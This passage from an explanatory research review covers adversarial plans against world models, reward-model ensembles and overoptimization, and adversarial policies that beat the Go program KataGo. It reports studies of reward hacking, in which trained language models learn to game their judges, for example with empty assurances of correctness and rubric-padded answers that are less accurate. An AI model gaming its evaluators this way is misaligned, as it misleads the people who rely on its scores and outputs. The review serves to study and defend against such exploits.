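Here $C$ is the original predicted cost, $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_r$ are the standard deviations of the cost and the mismatch over the candidates in the current round, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The check only has to penalize an adversarial plan more than a good one, by enough to offset the adversarial plan's lower predicted cost, so it can work even if it doesn't reliably identify bad plans.

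The network estimates a sum because many different blocks of five actions lead from one state to the same next state. On TwoRoom, its estimates explained 96% of the variance in the sums. A network that estimated each action separately did no better than predicting the average.

*ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) had already added such a mismatch to the planning cost, but its version recovers individual actions. The paper reports better planning across four world models and six tasks. Tian and colleagues compared the two targets using the same network and training data, so the middle row of this table shows results for *ACID*'s target but not its original network.

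| Planner | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom | Wall, replanning | Cube, replanning | TwoRoom, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | 39% | 64% | 77% | 88% | 70% | 85% |
| With individual actions read back | 64% | 71% | 78% | 76% | 75% | 83% |
| With sums read back | 76% | 79% | 81% | 89% | 81% | 87% |

On Wall, the round-trip check raised success to 76% without correcting the labels, and it added at most 3.1% to planning time in these tests. The advantage on Wall almost disappeared with replanning, partly because the standard procedure stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse. The largest gain from a single search was with MPPI on JEPA-WM, where success on Wall rose from 56% to 94%.

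The check lowered success where the adversarial rate was already low, from 67% to 52% on PushT with JEPA-WM and from 100% to 92% on PointMaze with DINO-WM. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the adversarial rate before using the check.

A longer search can also make the check less effective. On Wall, the checked planner solved 76% of problems after 30 rounds but only 65% after 60, probably because the search found more plans that passed the check and still failed. The check could also miss errors in the two networks that cancel out. If the world model predicts half the correct movement for every action, and $g$ infers twice the correct action from every movement, the inferred action matches the planned one exactly.

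### Penalizing disagreement among five predictors

Tian and colleagues also tried an ensemble on Wall. They retrained four predictors, added the released one, and penalized plans on which the five disagreed. The success rate rose from 39% to 61%, about half of the improvement that corrected labels gave. The round-trip check did better than the ensemble, at 76% (p = 0.002).

The faulty positions could plausibly explain the ensemble's limit. Predictors that learned the same halved rate would predict the same wrong position, so the error would not increase the spread of their predictions. But the paper did not measure how often all five predictors made the same error, so other explanations remain possible. The ensemble's gain may have come from plans with very large actions, where the predictors had little data and extrapolated differently.

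Other tests of disagreement penalties in latent planning also give mixed results. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) found that some penalty strengths raised success on Reacher, PushT and Cube, but every penalty tested lowered average success on TwoRoom. Changing the ensemble size made little difference on Reacher.

Disagreement tracks error better for some actions than for others. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) compared five predictors that differed only in their random seed. Disagreement ranked prediction errors well when the actions came from a policy trained for the task (correlation 0.68), but had no clear relationship to the errors when the actions were random (0.03). A planner's samples may look more like the random actions in the early rounds.

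Khan and Šiljak used three predictors with DINO-WM's encoder and measured errors in the block's physical position on PushT. The rank correlation between the predictors' disagreement and their error was 0.56 one step ahead and 0.22 by step 15 of an imagined sequence. On action sequences unlike those in the training data, the error after 10 steps was 2.6 times as large as usual, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as large.

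They also found a reason more varied starting weights might not help. The predictors barely used how the block had moved in earlier images, even on the slippery floor where its motion mattered. All the training data had the same friction, so training didn't require the predictors to learn about friction. If no member of an ensemble uses a piece of information, the members won't disagree because it is missing.

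*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) studied models of measured states rather than latent ones. A planner found actions that, according to the model, made a simulated humanoid float in midair. The paper concludes that ensembles don't prevent planners from exploiting model errors in this way, and suggests adversarial training as a remedy.

### Fine-tuning on perturbed trajectories

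In December 2025, *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* tried two ways of fine-tuning DINO-WM for planning. Online world modeling runs a gradient-based planner, carries out its plans in the simulator, and trains the model on what happened. Adversarial world modeling needs no simulator. It perturbs recorded latent states and actions to make the model's error as large as possible, and trains on the result:

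$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\|f_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\, a_t+\delta_a) - z_{t+1}\|^2\Big].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the predictor, and limits on $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ keep the perturbations small. They come from the fast gradient sign method with a random start. Ensemble adversarial training instead takes some of its perturbations from other models.

The target $z_{t+1}$ stays the same when the action changes, although a different action would lead to a different state. The training therefore makes the model less sensitive to small changes but doesn't teach it what the changed actions do. Online world modeling does supply their true outcomes.

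This table gives success rates for Adam, a gradient-based optimizer, and for the cross-entropy method.

| Task | Planner | Original model | Online | Adversarial | Original, replanning | Online, replanning | Adversarial, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | Adam | 54% | 52% | 82% | 76% | 76% | 92% |
| PushT | Cross-entropy | 78% | 90% | 94% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | Adam | 24% | 14% | 70% | 68% | 88% | 94% |
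| PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 90% | 62% | 88% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| Wall | Adam | 10% | 18% | 34% | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Wall | Cross-entropy | 32% | 54% | 30% | 82% | 90% | 94% |

The fine-tuning team measured a 32% success rate for the original model on Wall, using a single cross-entropy search. They could not reproduce the 74% that DINO-WM reported.

Adversarial world modeling helped the gradient-based planner on every task. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain all of this gain, because the cross-entropy method, which uses no gradients, also improved on PushT, from 78% to 94%. The model's errors on the planner's action sequences shrank relative to its errors on recorded sequences.

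On Wall, a single cross-entropy search succeeded 30% of the time after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with 32% without it. The labeling fault may be part of the reason. If the fine-tuning used the same stored positions, it repeated the wrong targets, which perturbing the inputs could not correct.

### Attacks on what the model sees

Researchers describe another kind of attack on world models, in which someone tampers with the camera image. An adversarial plan instead starts from a genuine image, and the planner changes only the actions.

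Rathbun and colleagues give two examples of tampering. A state hallucination attack changes the image slightly so that the encoder outputs the latent state of a different scene, and the planner starts from the wrong state. A dynamic shift attack makes the model predict the effect of a different action from the one the planner proposes. They found that encoders trained on adversarial images resist both attacks better. Such an encoder would not by itself fix the errors on Wall, where the encoder received an unaltered image and the model mispredicted the effect of the actions.

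In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested similar attacks on four agents from the Dreamer family, which learn their policies inside a world model. Attacks on the agents' value estimates and latent states could be as damaging as attacks on the policy.

Some of these attacks transfer between models. *BadWAM* (2026) tests attacks on world-action models, which predict both future images and a robot's actions. An attack built on one variant left another with a task success rate of 71.3%, compared with 67.0% after an attack built on that second variant itself. Across all pairs tested, transferred attacks were only 2.0 to 4.7 percentage points weaker than direct ones.

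*BadWorld* (2026) found transfer in only one direction between two video world models. Images altered using Matrix-Game-2.0 lowered the quality of Astra's videos, but images altered using Astra hardly affected Matrix-Game-2.0. The paper suggests that resizing the images for the other model destroyed the small perturbations. Action sequences don't need resizing, so the result is weak evidence about whether adversarial plans transfer.

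### Errors that separately trained checkpoints share

No published experiment appears to have optimized a plan on one world model and measured how often it fools another trained separately. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) has the closest measurement, which tests whether several versions of a model misjudge the same plans.

They took 128 candidate plans from the last round of a cross-entropy search and ran each one in the simulator. Each version of the model, or checkpoint, then scored the same plans. They removed any error that only shifts or rescales all the costs, because that can't change which plan looks best. For the 13 plans with the lowest true costs, they calculated the correlation between two checkpoints' remaining errors. One minus that correlation is the fraction of error that the checkpoints don't share.

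The checkpoints came from three training recipes, which differed in data and loss, with three random seeds per recipe. The last two columns of the table show how much averaging three checkpoints' scores helped, as a percentage of the gap between the starting model's choice of plan and the choice made with true outcomes.

| World model and task | Unshared error, one recipe | Unshared error, different recipes | Gain from averaging, one recipe | Gain from averaging, different recipes |
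|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, PushT | 20% | 29% | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | 10% | 16% | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| LeWM, Reacher | 13% | 16% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| LeWM, Cube | 7% | 13% | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| DINO-WM, PushT | 1% | 16% | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | 9% | 32% | 7.5 | 14.7 |

Checkpoints that differed only in seed shared at least 80% of this error on average for every task. If 10% of the error variance is unshared, averaging three checkpoints removes less than 7% of the total, and averaging any number removes at most 10%. Mixing recipes gave a larger gain in all six rows, although none of the differences was statistically significant on its own.

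Adding a disagreement penalty to the average made the choice among fixed candidates slightly worse. The average alone beat a single checkpoint in 16 of 18 configurations, and the penalized average did so in 12. But when the agent replanned on PushT with LeWM, the penalized average succeeded 92.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the average alone. A single checkpoint succeeded 89.6% of the time, and giving it three times as many samples didn't help.

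In one problem on Cube, each of three checkpoints chose a plan that failed, and two of them chose the same plan. The penalized average of their scores was best for a different plan, which left the cube 1.6 cm from its goal. So an ensemble's combined scores can favor a good plan even when every member chooses a failing one, as long as the members don't all overrate the same plan.

These figures probably overstate how much error fully separate models would share, because all the checkpoints for a task started from one released model and had only 1,500 further training updates each. Nobody has yet made the same measurement on models that start from different weights, encoders and recordings.

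## Reward-model ensembles with shared and separate pretraining

Experiments on reward models have compared ensembles whose members share a pretrained starting point with ensembles whose members don't. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. To make one, developers usually take a pretrained language model and fine-tune it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Fine-tuning fits the score $r$ so that

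$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.

Developers then optimize answers against the score. In best-of-$n$ selection, the language model writes $n$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model $\pi$ to maximize

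$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from that of the original model $\pi_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving.

Both methods resemble planning with a world model, because the optimizer also keeps answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking or overoptimization when the score keeps rising while the real quality falls. The KL penalty acts roughly like a perturbation budget, which most planners lack.

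### Five pretrainings, five fine-tunings each

For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models at each size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text drawn from a common corpus. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

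The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a dialogue as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without contradicting them. The reward models learned from human preferences for the first two tasks, and from examples of whether one text follows from another for the third. Within each task and size, the 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

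The reward models' scores diverged once answers were selected for high scores. In the best-of-$n$ test, one reward model selected the answer it scored highest from 64 summaries or 32 dialogue replies, and the other models scored that answer. The table gives the average gain over a random answer measured by the other models, as a percentage of the gain measured by the selecting model. These percentages are calculated from the published scores.

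| Size of reward models | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, different pretraining | Dialogue, same pretraining | Dialogue, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 94% | 80% | 92% | 78% |
| 770 million | 92% | 74% | 90% | 79% |
| 3 billion | 89% | 76% | 89% | 81% |

Models with the same pretraining showed about nine-tenths of the gain, and models with different pretraining showed between three-quarters and four-fifths. So some of the agreement between fine-tuned copies comes from errors inherited from their common starting point. The gain shown by separately pretrained models can also include errors that all 25 models share.

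### Results for best-of-n selection

Each ensemble had five members, which shared one pretrained model in a fine-tuning ensemble and had separate ones in a pretraining ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues combined the members' scores by taking their mean, median, minimum, or mean minus standard deviation. The preference formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so each member could add its own constant to every score for a prompt, which would make the minimum and median meaningless. The researchers prevented this by adding a small training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

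The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred answers selected by the 3-billion-parameter reward models over ordinary answers from the original language model.

| How scores were combined | Summaries, fine-tuning ensemble | Summaries, pretraining ensemble | Dialogue, fine-tuning ensemble | Dialogue, pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
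| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

A single reward model reached 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on dialogue. On summaries, going from a single model to a fine-tuning ensemble helped less than then pretraining the ensemble's members separately. The plain mean did best in every column, so penalizing disagreement did not help here. Subtracting the standard deviation did help slightly on summaries with the smallest reward models, whose scores vary more.

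### Results for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning moves the language model much further from its starting point than best-of-64 selection does. The next table gives the larger reward model's average score for Reddit summaries when each ensemble uses the mean of its members' scores. With a strong penalty ($\lambda = 0.5$), which keeps the language model close to the original, scores ranged from about −0.97 to −0.71.

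| Size of reward models | KL penalty $\lambda$ | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, weakening the penalty $\lambda$ from 0.03 to 0.01 made the summaries worse for the single model and both kinds of ensemble, though least for the pretraining ensemble. At 770 million parameters, only the pretraining ensemble benefited from the weaker penalty. At 3 billion, the two kinds of ensemble were about equal. The dialogue results for the smallest models followed the same pattern. When $\lambda$ fell from 0.05 to 0.025, the score dropped from 1.03 to −0.35 with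 a single model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with a fine-tuning ensemble, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with a pretraining ensemble.

These scores may be too favorable because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the models under test. Eisenstein and colleagues also had PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen this data, compare answers. Its comparisons also favored the ensembles but revealed more reward hacking than the larger reward model's scores had. Even a larger, more accurate checker can miss errors in models trained on the same data as it was.

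### Flaws that survived separate pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which the optimized answers had drifted from both the original model's answers and the training data. They found five, all of which remained with a pretraining ensemble of 770-million-parameter models:

- In dialogue, about half of the answers turned into lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
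- Reddit summaries became twice as long.
- The longest passage that these summaries shared with the original post also doubled in length.
- News summaries became much shorter.
- News summaries also left out most specifics, which the researchers tracked by counting numbers.

The flaws have different causes. People slightly preferred Reddit summaries that were longer or copied more of the source, and optimization made these preferences extreme. Separate pretraining could not remove these flaws because every ensemble member learned from the same preferences. That does not explain the lists, which were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization can move answers far from the training data, where all members extrapolate in the same wrong way. Ensembles tend to show uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers but too little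 far from the data.

An ensemble can also fail when only some of its members share an error. Optimizing against each of the five reward models separately raised the share of outputs written as lists to about half for only three of them, but optimizing against the mean of all five also raised it to about half.

The shorter news summaries result partly from the objective. A summary that says less has fewer chances to contradict the article, so even a perfectly accurate judge of consistency might give it a higher score. Both kinds of ensemble helped only a little on this task. The equivalent for a planner would be a badly chosen goal, which better world models can't correct.

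### Why an earlier study was more optimistic

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that ensembles almost eliminated overoptimization. They used only fine-tuning ensembles, whose five members shared pretrained weights and data and differed only in the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. More diverse members therefore can't explain the better results.

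They compared the mean with two more cautious rules, the minimum and

$$R = \bar r - c\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i - \bar r)^2,$$

where $r_i$ is the score from member $i$, $\bar r$ the mean of the $k$ scores and $c$ the weight of the disagreement penalty. In best-of-$n$ selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved the final result by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Neither cautious rule showed any overoptimization, but the mean did when labels were noisy.

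In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 was enough to prevent it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. With noisy labels, the variance among members rose about 2.5-fold when the language model was trained on their mean, but only about 20% with the disagreement penalty. So training on the mean had exploited errors specific to some members, and the disagreement penalty largely stopped this.

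The labels probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues took theirs from a larger "gold" reward model rather than directly from people. This model chose the better answer in each pair, and they then swapped a quarter of the choices at random. Random swaps don't favor any type of answer, whereas human preferences can push every ensemble member in the same direction, for example towards longer answers. The gold model was also used to measure final quality, so if it overrated lists or long answers, an ensemble that learned to do the same would count as a success.

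The studies also differed in how much they optimized, but neither consistently optimized more. Coste and colleagues selected from far more answers, while Eisenstein and colleagues ran reinforcement learning roughly to convergence at each penalty strength, instead of recording results along a single run. The two sets of results are compatible if ensembles remove errors specific to one member but leave shared ones, and if the synthetic test contained few shared errors that it could detect.

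### When averaging provably works

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, turned this idea into a theorem. The language model that best trades reward against the KL penalty gives each answer the probability

$$\pi_{r,\lambda}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

If a reward model overrates an answer by $\delta$, the answer's probability relative to correctly rated ones grows by a factor of $e^{\delta/\lambda}$. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, an error of 0.5 makes the answer about 150 times as likely. Halving $\lambda$ squares that factor, so weakening the penalty can make errors dominate that hardly mattered before.

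Their bound compares two language models optimized for different rewards $r$ and $s$. Their true rewards $r^*$ differ by at most

$$C_\lambda\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}\;\|r - s\|,$$

where the last factor is the typical difference between $r$ and $s$ on the original model's answers. Now let $r$ be the average of $n$ reward models drawn independently from some distribution of training runs, and let $s = \bar r$ be the average over that whole distribution. The difference between them shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and so does the bound.

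If the reward models are unbiased ($\bar r = r^*$), a large enough ensemble therefore gives the same result as optimizing the true reward. If they share a bias, the ensemble converges just as fast to the result of optimizing the biased reward. This matches the flaws that Eisenstein and colleagues found, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no ensemble experiments.

The theorem also helps explain the advantage of separate pretraining. In a fine-tuning ensemble, $\bar r$ is an average over fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model, so errors from that model's peculiarities are part of the bias. In a pretraining ensemble, $\bar r$ also averages over pretraining runs, so errors from each pretrained model's peculiarities are individual errors that cancel out. Errors from anything all the runs share, such as the preference data, stay in the bias in both cases.

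The bound is too loose to show how many members a designer needs. In the worst case, $C_\lambda$ is $e^{2m/\lambda}/\lambda$, where $m$ is the largest possible reward. For $m = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, that is about 5 billion.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a more practical measure for correlated errors. If $J$ scorers have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

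$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. They estimated that four real reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of scorers would be worth only 1.8. The estimate is uncertain because it measures errors against another reward model's scores. Noise in those scores looks like shared error, and any error that this model shares with the four goes uncounted.

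Afrin and Shihab also tested best-of-32 selection on school mathematics problems, where the right answers are known. Five reward models combined chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average, and overrated their choices less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat the mean. Choosing by mean score gave a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had one among the 32 candidates.

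### Members from different model families

The T5 models shared a design and a text corpus, so models from different developers provide a stronger test. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics without showing it the answers. The reward was the average log-probability that four language models gave to "Yes" when asked whether the Qwen model's solution was correct. Three were fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, and the fourth was the Qwen model itself, which changed during training.

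Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising, as it had when the Qwen model was the only judge. Training had produced styles of reasoning that most of the judges accepted even when the solution was wrong. With a single judge, these included empty assurances that the answer had to be correct. A joint search against judges from four families therefore still found shared errors, which could be confirmed as errors because the correct answers were known. In the single-judge version, giving the judge the correct answer for 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

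Errors found by searching against only one reward model may transfer less. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searched for bad answers that large reward models score highly. A 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, and a 340-billion-parameter one gave them to answers without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all between models. A second reward model left out of the search could have caught many of these answers, much as the ImageNet network left out of a joint search caught many targeted errors.

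Ignoring answers on which judges from different model families disagree can also improve training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical questions, using Gemini and DeepSeek models as judges. Training on DeepSeek's scores alone gave a benchmark score of 0.338, while averaging the two judges' scores gave 0.307. Ignoring the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised the benchmark score to 0.347, but ignoring 14% gave a worse result than ignoring none.

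Models from different families can make the same mistake because they apply the same criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions using a judge that checked each answer against a list of requirements. Three leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then compared its answers with those of the untrained model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the list, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but longer and less accurate. About 90% of the list's weight rewarded including something rather than avoiding errors.

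### Comparison with world models

These experiments vary what makes ensemble members independent while an optimizer searches for high scores. The world-model experiments have not done this. The checkpoints that Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues compared all started from one released model, so they most resemble a fine-tuning ensemble. The T5 results suggest that separately pretrained encoders and predictors would share fewer errors, but that a planner could still exploit whatever the members learned from the same recordings, such as the faulty positions in the Wall data.

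The effect may not be the same size in ensembles of world models. A reward model outputs one number, while a world model predicts a sequence of states, so a disagreement test has more to compare. World models also learn from recorded outcomes rather than opinions, so designers can check a suspect plan by running it in a simulator.

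## Go programs that lose to the same strategy

The reward models in the last section only score finished answers. Programs that play the board game Go plan ahead, so researchers can use them to test whether actions that defeat one planner also defeat planners built by other teams. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

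### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a tree search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search repeatedly follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a new position, which the network then evaluates. In programs of this kind, the search follows the move $a$ from position $s$ with the highest value of

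$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached so far after the move, and $P$ is the network's probability for the move. $N(s)$ is the number of times the search has passed through the position, called visits, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it has tried the move there. $c$ controls how widely the search explores. If the network overrates the positions that follow a move, $Q$ is too high, and KataGo becomes more likely to play that move.

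An attacker can only place stones under the normal rules while KataGo replies. It can't slightly alter every point on the board, as one can alter every pixel in a photograph. A winning adversary is therefore a way of choosing a sequence of actions, so it resembles an adversarial plan more than a perturbed image.

### Training an adversary against a frozen copy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such an adversary. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its parameters. The training worked as follows:

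1. Start the adversary's network from random weights.
2. Let it play against a frozen copy of KataGo, and train it only on its own moves.
3. In the adversary's tree search, take the opponent's replies from KataGo's network.
4. Once the adversary wins often enough, switch to a later version of KataGo or give KataGo more visits.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It lured KataGo into passing, which ended the game when the scoring rules favored the adversary. After KataGo's last move in these games, its network estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of them. The adversary's own network predicted the results almost perfectly, so a network trained on such games can judge them correctly. Letting KataGo search with eight visits per move cut the adversary's win rate to 15%, and a hand-written rule against early passing stopped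 the attack entirely.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against KataGo with that rule in place. Training the new adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it found a strategy that also works against deep search. The table shows its results against KataGo without the passing rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
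| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" estimates that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware.

### The cyclic trap

The adversary first builds a small group of stones that looks unable to avoid capture. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that join up into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. In a game that Wang and colleagues analyze in detail, a person who had played for only a few months might have found the moves that save the ring.

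KataGo's creator, David Wu, argued in a discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that the ring itself causes the error. KataGo solves similar problems when there is no large ring, and in many of the misjudged positions the error disappears if someone edits the board to break the ring.

The adversary played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked at about novice level, so it beats KataGo only by exploiting this error.

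More search helps KataGo, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the decisive mistake with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it found no winning move even with a billion visits. The adversary had also adapted to deeper search, so KataGo had to look further ahead to see the danger. In the adversary's wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to escape came about 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 moves for an earlier adversary facing 1,600 visits.

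People can use the strategy too. A Go expert on the team learned it from the adversary's game records and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the same server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

### Transfer to Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary, without retraining, against two programs from other teams. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). With so few wins, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 12% against Leela Zero and from about 1% to 8% against ELF OpenGo. Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo used 80,000, enough for both to play better than any person.

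Even these low rates are strong evidence of a shared flaw. Wang, the paper's lead author, calculated that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would be among the world's best 250. But the adversary loses to weak amateurs, so it could hardly have won any of these games by ordinary good play.

(People do occasionally beat such programs without a trick, at least with a head start. In July 2026, Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) reported that South Korea's Shin Jin-seo had beaten KataGo 2–1 by avoiding fights. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move.)

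But the adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, so most of its success did not transfer. One possible reason is that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo handle rings better. Another is that the adversary's search still simulated KataGo, so it planned for replies that the other programs didn't make. Adversaries could be specific even to one version of KataGo, as one trained against the latest version did worse against an earlier, weaker version.

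The results of human players favor the second explanation. The expert on the team, who could adapt to the opponent's replies, also beat Leela Zero with 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo and several more programs. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among them. The flaw therefore seems much more common than the transfer rates suggest. Similarly, targeted attacks on one ImageNet classifier rarely transferred to others, but a joint search found many shared errors.

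The transfer rates also count wins in full games, whereas an ensemble fails when its members misjudge the same position. Leela Zero chooses its own moves, so the adversary has to lure it into a new trap. Members of an ensemble would all evaluate the same position, and KataGo and Leela Zero might both misjudge a ring that Leela Zero would seldom have built. Wang pointed to a video as showing positions that KataGo, Golaxy and FineArt all misjudge, though the team had not confirmed this. If they do, comparing the three programs' evaluations would not reveal the error.

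### Three defenses

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved versions, and it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense on later versions of KataGo, along with two other defenses. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against that adversary. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. The table shows how often adversaries beat the defended programs.

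| Defended program | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, trained further | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | From the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained, cyclic | 512 | 81% |
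| KataGo after nine rounds | Same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Original, not retrained | 512 | 2.5% |
| Transformer program | Cyclic, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. This attack doesn't involve rings, so fixing one weakness did not remove the others.

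The nine-round defense worked well against adversaries that KataGo had already met. With 256 visits, each new version soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training on. But training the new cyclic adversary in the table took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. The defense did make some attacks harder, as the low win rate at 4,096 visits shows. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed adversary took little computing power, but finding new ones to train against took 18 times as much as the defense itself. Ensemble adversarial training had similar limits on ImageNet, where it protected classifiers mainly against attacks like those in the training data.

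### Why the programs share the flaw

Wu had suggested that convolutional networks might be responsible. Their small filters may lead them to learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and this rule may fail on a large ring. All the programs that the cyclic attack was known to beat probably used such networks. (Golaxy and FineArt are closed-source, so Tseng and colleagues could only infer their design.)

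This is probably not the whole explanation, because the transformer program had a different design and learned only from its own games, yet it misjudged rings even on 11×11 boards. Tseng and colleagues therefore think self-play, in which a program trains by playing against itself, is a likely cause. An opponent that plays the same way may never create the positions that would expose an error. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid misjudging rings.

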